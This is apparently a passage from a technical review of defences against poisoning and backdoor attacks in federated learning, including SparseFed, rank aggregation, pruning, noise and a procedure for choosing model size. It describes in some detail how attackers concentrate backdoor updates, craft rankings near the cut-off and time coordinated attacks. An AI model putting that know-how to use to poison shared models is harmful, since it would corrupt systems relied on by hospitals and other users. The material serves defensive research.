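Panda and colleagues say SparseFed lowers accuracy by no more than 1%, but their measurements show a loss of 3 points at $k$ = 50,000 and 10 points at $k$ = 1,000. They used 1,000 or 5,000 for most of their CIFAR-10 tests, so the low attack success rate probably comes with a loss of 7 to 10 points. They also report strong protection at $k$ = 50,000, but in those tests clients sent a gradient after every training step, which requires far more communication than ordinary federated averaging. Another of their tables shows a 25.6% attack success rate against SparseFed for the same dataset and the same 2% share of malicious clients.

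A small $k$ limits learning as well as poisoning. Training ran for 2,400 rounds, so with $k$ = 1,000 the server could change at most 2.4 million parameters, leaving at least 63% of the network unchanged. With $k$ = 50,000, it could change every parameter about 18 times. SparseFed differs from freezing part of the model because it can change different parameters in each round.

The paper also proves a limit on how far the attacker can move the final model. Without sparsification, the poisoned and clean models differ by at most

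$$\Lambda(1+dc)^{\Lambda}\rho$$

and with it, by at most

$$\Lambda(1+2kc)^{\Lambda}(\rho+2\gamma)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, $c$ is an upper limit on how strongly one parameter's gradient responds to changes in the model, $\rho$ is the most the attacker can add to an averaged update, and $\gamma$ is the size of the changes the server leaves out. The second formula contains $2k$ because the clean and poisoned runs may each change a different set of $k$ parameters.

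Replacing $d$ with $2k$ removes the direct dependence on model size, but both limits are too loose to guarantee anything. With $\Lambda = 1$ and $c = 1/4$, the value the paper derives for a single-layer network, the multiplier falls from about 1.6 million to 25,000. The server also leaves out most of each update, so $\gamma$ can be larger than $\rho$. Model size also affects $\rho$, because the theorem measures it by adding up absolute changes, and in this network that sum can reach about 12,800 for an update of length 5.

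SparseFed fails completely without clipping, because the attacker can scale up an update until it fills the top $k$. Even with clipping, SparseFed should be weakest against backdoors that need few parameters. An honest update of length 5 spread evenly over 6.6 million parameters changes each by about 0.002. A malicious update of the same length that touches only 100 parameters changes each by 0.5. Averaging over 100 clients reduces that to 0.005, which is still enough to rank among the largest changes.

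Backdoors in rare-word vectors have this concentrated form. Panda and colleagues repeated a sentence backdoor from Bagdasaryan and colleagues on Reddit comments. It took hold slightly faster under SparseFed than under clipping alone, but it also faded faster. They hadn't tuned $k$ for that network. They also tested an attacker that knew in advance which parameters the server would change, and this knowledge gained it almost nothing. But that attacker changed only those parameters, so the test doesn't cover an attacker that pushes a few others into the top $k$.

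### Sending rankings instead of values

Clipping is necessary because clients can send numbers of any size. A server can avoid that problem by accepting only rankings. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) presents federated rank learning, a defence of this kind against poisoning. It relies on the observation that a large network with random weights contains smaller networks that already do the task well. The random weights never change. Each client ranks the connections in each layer by how useful they are on its own data, and the server adds up each connection's positions across the clients' rankings and keeps the connections with the highest totals.

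A malicious client can't scale up a ranking, but it can still change a close result. Suppose a layer has four connections, A to D, and the server keeps two. Each client gives 4 points to its highest-ranked connection, down to 1 for its lowest. Four honest clients produce totals of 16, 11, 9 and 4, so the server would keep A and B. If a malicious fifth client reverses the honest order, it adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The totals become 17, 13, 12 and 8, and the server still keeps A and B. If it instead gives 4 points to C, 3 to D, 2 to A and 1 to B, then C beats B by 13 to 12 and replaces it.

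Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build an attack in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*. The attack estimates which connections are close to the cut-off and searches for the rankings that change the result most. They tested it with 1,000 clients, 25 of them in each round and 20% malicious. The accuracies below are calculated from the relative losses they report.

| Dataset | No attack | Reversed rankings | Rankings aimed at the cut-off |
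|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 98.0% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 73.0% | 24.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| EMNIST | 78.1% | 66.6% | 34.4% |

The attacker didn't need to see honest clients' rankings. CIFAR-10 accuracy was still only about 30% when the share of malicious clients was halved to 10%. The attack also removed at least 40% of the model's accuracy when rankings were combined with each of seven robust aggregation rules. These were all untargeted attacks, so the results don't show how well rankings resist backdoors.

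Limiting clients to a finite number of rankings gives little protection in a large model, though it is one argument for using rankings. Ten connections have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and a thousand have more than $10^{2500}$. The number of connections close to the cut-off is what limits the attacker, and it depends on how strongly honest clients agree. When Gong and colleagues made the clients' data more varied, the attack did more damage.

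### Removing neurons

A server can also prune the model, which means deleting neurons or connections that seem unnecessary. After training, the server runs clean examples through the network and deletes the neurons that stay inactive. In the two-number classifier, the second number is zero in all the clean data, so pruning would delete the second weight and the backdoor with it.

Pruning depends on the server's examples. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, lists several methods for pruning after aggregation, all of which require the server to have clean data. The paper describes that assumption as contrary to the privacy that federated learning promises. The examples also have to cover every honest client's data. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, the neurons that recognise it may look idle on the server's sample, and pruning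 would remove them. Pruning would also leave in place a backdoor that shares neurons with the main task.

Pruning during training also lowers the update dimension. In the digit network, removing half the units in both hidden layers cuts the parameters from 199,210 to 89,610. This reduces the median's worst-case error, which grows with $\sqrt{d}$, by only a third, compared with 90% when the server freezes everything except the output layer. The attacker can also adapt to the smaller network in later rounds. Dao and colleagues didn't test pruning, so their results don't show whether it protects better than training a smaller network from the start.

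### Clients that train narrower models

In some federations, weaker devices train only part of a network. For example, a client may train the first half or quarter of the channels in each layer, and the server averages each parameter over the clients that trained it. A malicious client with a narrow model can do less damage because it can change fewer parameters. But full-width clients gain influence over the remaining parameters, because fewer clients are included in those averages.

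Suppose ten equally weighted clients include three at full width, three at half width and four at quarter width. Halving the channels on both sides of a layer leaves a quarter of its weights, so the half-width clients train about a quarter of the model and the quarter-width clients about a sixteenth. Only the three full-width clients train the other three quarters. If one of them is malicious, its update makes up a tenth of the average in the part that all ten clients train, but a third in the part that only full-width clients train. A median over those three clients would tolerate only one malicious client.

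*FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used this mix of widths with ResNet-18 in a system where a language model writes the server's aggregation rule. The language model inspects the clients' updates every ten rounds and can test a few candidate models on 500 labelled images. With plain averaging, mixing widths instead of training every client at full width lowered the full model's accuracy from 87.3% to 74.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.2% to 46.1% on CIFAR-100.

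The tests with malicious clients used ten clients, all full-width, three of them malicious. When those three sent reversed updates at triple size, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10% with plain averaging, which is no better than guessing, and 57.2% with the median. The rules written by the language model kept accuracy at 85.2%, and FLTrust, which trains a reference update on the same 500 images, kept it at 86.0%. When the malicious clients trained on wrong labels instead, accuracy was 71.2% with the median and 78.9% with plain averaging.

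These experiments don't show whether mixed widths make poisoning easier, but they do show that filtering a mixed-width federation can exclude honest clients. In one of two CIFAR-10 runs with mixed widths and no malicious clients, the language model's rule excluded two half-width clients. The half-width model then reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 79.1% in the other run. A server needs to compare narrow clients with other narrow clients before it treats their updates as suspicious.

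### Clipping with added noise

Random noise can hide or weaken a small malicious change that clipping lets through. Its effect depends strongly on model size. If the server adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $d$ parameters, the typical length of the noise is

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

The table compares two ways of choosing $\sigma$ when updates have a maximum length of 1.

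| Parameters | Noise length if $\sigma$ = 0.001 | $\sigma$ that keeps the length at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.0001 |

At a fixed $\sigma$, the noise is a tenth as long as a clipped update in the smallest model, which has 10,000 parameters, and ten times as long in the largest, which has 100 million. The longer noise gives no more protection against a backdoor that lies along one direction, because the noise in any single direction still has standard deviation 0.001. Keeping the noise's total length at 1 avoids the extra disturbance, but the largest model then has only a hundredth as much noise in that direction as the smallest.

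Suppose one of 100 clients in each round is malicious and always pushes in the same direction. If the server clips each update to length 1 and averages them, the attacker moves the model by 0.01 per round, which is ten times the noise in that direction when $\sigma$ is 0.001. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.01 would match the attack, but in a model with a million parameters the total noise would then be ten times as long as a clipped update. The effect on accuracy depends on how many directions matter to the main task. If only a few thousand do, most of the noise is harmless, but if most of the million do, training may fail.

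In 2019, Sun and colleagues found that adding a little noise let them use a looser clipping limit on handwritten digits, but noise worked less well on a larger problem. When Panda and colleagues applied the noise variance they attribute to that study, 0.001, to their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell by at least 12 points with no attack. In their comparison of defences, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 reduced accuracy from 90.0% to 70.5%. In a network of 6.6 million parameters, noise of that size has length 64, while the updates had a maximum length of 5. Noise with strict clipping mostly stopped the attack, but SparseFed did so with about 10 points more accuracy.

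Those amounts of noise were too small to give any formal privacy guarantee. A designer who wants such a guarantee as well as robust aggregation has to decide who adds the noise. If each client adds it before sending an update, honest updates differ more from one another, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from them.

For a rough estimate, suppose 90 of 100 clients are honest and would all send the same update, but each adds noise with $\sigma$ = 0.001 to a million parameters. Ten malicious clients can shift the median by $0.14\sigma$ on every parameter, or 0.14 in total. They could shift a plain average about as far if the server clipped updates to the length of a typical noisy one, so the median provides no extra protection. Filtering whole updates would do better, since the attack that gets past a loose filter with 100 clients shifts the average by about $32\sigma$, or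 0.032. If the server adds the noise after aggregation, honest updates stay as similar as they were without noise, but clients have to trust the server with their exact updates.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

All these defences have settings that depend on the expected share of malicious clients, and published tests assume very different shares. Panda and colleagues assumed 1% to 2%, Dao and colleagues 10%, Gong and colleagues 20%, and the FedReason experiments 30%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a word backdoor when 0.01% of clients were malicious.

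Shejwalkar argues that much of the research on untargeted poisoning assumes unrealistic attackers. He considers only two of eight combinations of attacker knowledge and ability practical. In the first, the attacker poisons data before training without seeing the model. In the second, the attacker controls clients, sees the model in each round and sends arbitrary updates. He found that federated learning was highly robust under realistic conditions, even with simple defences that need little computation.

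The number of participants explains much of this. An attacker who wants to control 10% of the participants needs 100,000 phones in a federation of a million, but only one hospital in a federation of ten. Shejwalkar's conclusion is also about untargeted poisoning, and a share of malicious clients too small to do harm that way can still be enough to plant a backdoor on rare inputs.

Setting a defense to tolerate too many malicious clients reduces accuracy. In Panda and colleagues' tests of Bulyan on CIFAR-10 with no attack, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 23.5% when the defense was set to tolerate ten malicious clients in 100 instead of two.

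The average share of malicious clients isn't enough to choose the setting, because random selection sometimes puts several in the same round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, about 0.8% of rounds contain four or more malicious clients. Krum can tolerate at most three among ten, so the attacker exceeds that limit in two or three rounds out of 300.

### When other settings matter more than size

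Dao and colleagues' experiments show how much the outcome can change while the model stays the same. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected ten clients per round. The attack began after the model had converged. In one version, the malicious clients attacked whenever the server happened to select them over 300 rounds. In the other, all ten took part in a single round and scaled up their updates. The table gives the attack success rate for a fixed pixel pattern, averaged over 30 rounds.

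| Rule | Repeated attack, random selection | Single scaled-up attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Krum was the best of these defences against the repeated attack and the worst against the single one. The single attack's scaled-up malicious updates are far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum can treat them as a consistent group. The trimmed mean showed the opposite pattern because the repeated attack made only subtle changes. Comparing model sizes under just one of these attacks could lead a designer to choose a size and defence that fail under the other.

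The success of coordinated attacks also depends on how clients are selected. In one such attack, each malicious client plants a different piece of the trigger. Its inventors had selected the malicious clients together. When Dao and colleagues selected clients at random, the attack succeeded only 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on handwritten characters. It was stronger and lasted longer when they selected the malicious clients together. They also found that Neurotoxin's durability depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset.

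A high server learning rate strengthens both the attacker's changes during the attack and the honest clients' corrections afterwards. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate of 0.1 slowed the attack but made the backdoor last longer. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

A simple calculation shows how much the learning rate could affect a backdoor's durability. Suppose an honest round at a learning rate of 1 removes 5% of the backdoor's strength, and the percentage removed is proportional to the rate. The backdoor loses half its strength in about 14 rounds at a rate of 1, and in about 138 rounds at 0.1. Changing the learning rate could easily hide a difference in durability between a small and a large model. Dao and colleagues used one network per dataset, so their experiments can't show how large the effect of model size would have been.

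### A procedure for choosing the size

A designer should begin by specifying the attacker's goal and a realistic number of malicious clients. If the federation consists of a few organisations, the designer should plan for at least one compromised member in every round. If it consists of phones, the designer can start by estimating how many devices an attacker could plausibly control and how often the server would select them. The designer should also set the lowest acceptable accuracy and the highest acceptable attack success rate before seeing any results.

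The next step is to train several widths of one architecture with no attack, to measure how much accuracy is lost by shrinking the model and how often the backdoor trigger works on a clean model. Dao and colleagues tested one attack that optimises its trigger against the current model, and the trigger fooled the model on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning. Without that baseline, a designer would blame the poisoning for errors that the clean model already made. The designer should also measure the attack's success on different images from those used to plant the backdoor, which the original Neurotoxin experiments did not do, according to Dao and colleagues.

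The clean runs also show how long honest updates are at each width, so the designer can set the clipping limit at the same percentile for every width, for example at the length that 90% of honest updates stay below. In one of Panda and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate was 100% with a limit of 10, 13.6% with a limit of 5, and 1.4% with a limit of 1, but the lowest limit also reduced accuracy to 69%. Using one limit for all widths could therefore affect the results more than width itself does. The limit should also fall with the clients' learning rate, because honest updates shrink late in training and a fixed limit would still let the attacker send long ones. Lowering the limit this way reduced one attack's success against both the trimmed mean and Bulyan from 100% to about 82%.

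The designer then attacks the model at every width and records main-task accuracy, attack success rate and durability. For a backdoor, the designer records both the average success rate near the end and the highest in any round, because an operator might release the model when the backdoor is most successful. Durability needs a fixed threshold; Dao and colleagues count the rounds in which success stays above 50% after the attack stops. The designer also records accuracy separately for clients with unusual data, since robust rules can exclude those clients with little effect on the overall average.

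Comparing model sizes requires several random seeds. In the FedReason experiments with very uneven data, plain averaging reached 71.1%, 64.2% and 61.9% in three runs with no attack. With that standard deviation of 4.8 points, the difference between two model sizes has a standard error of about 3.9 points with three runs each, and about 2 points with twelve. Using the same division of data for every size in each run should reduce this error. The comparison also requires the controls for accuracy and convergence that the earlier width experiments lacked.

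A designer needs to test a defence with attacks adapted to it. With a clipping limit of 5, Panda and colleagues' basic attack succeeded on 13.6% of the chosen images, while a stronger one, in which malicious clients coordinated and trained within the limit, reached 100%. The stronger test also had twice the share of malicious clients, so the adaptation doesn't explain the whole increase. On MNIST, aiming rankings at the cut-off raised the loss from less than 1% to 56% with the same number of malicious clients. A designer who tests only standard attacks may choose a model size because it best resists an attack that nobody would use against that system.

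The most informative comparison uses a small, fully trainable model, a large, fully trainable model, and a large model in which clients can change only as many parameters as the small one has. A designer can build the third by freezing layers or using adapters. If it resists attack like the small model, limiting how many parameters clients can change was probably enough. If it behaves like the fully trainable large model, the extra capacity in the frozen part is probably helping the attacker. Hoang's experiments couldn't separate these two explanations.

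### An invented example

Suppose twelve hospitals train a model to read chest X-rays, and one of them may be malicious. The attacker wants a small mark on an image to make the model miss a tumour. The hospitals require at least 90% accuracy. They accept an attack success rate of up to 20% during an attack if it falls below 5% within 50 rounds after the attack ends. All the numbers here are invented. The designer averages accuracy and attack success over ten runs under the strongest attack they could find, and retunes the clipping limit for each version.

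| Version | Trainable parameters | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Rounds until below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully trainable | 2 million | 88% | 12% | 20 |
| Large, fully trainable | 50 million | 93% | 70% | 300 |
| Large, mostly frozen | 2 million | 92% | 15% | 80 |

None of the three models meets every requirement. The small model isn't accurate enough, and the fully trainable large one is too easy to backdoor. The mostly frozen one fails only because the backdoor lasts too long, so the designer raises the server learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 and repeats the tests. The attack success rate rises to 18%, but it now falls below 5% after 25 rounds, and accuracy stays at 92%.

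The hospitals can use this version, but they shouldn't deploy a model straight after a round that included an unchecked hospital, because the backdoor can still work on 18% of marked images during an attack. If they can't arrange 25 trustworthy rounds before each release, they need a lower limit on attack success, and the small model may then be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.
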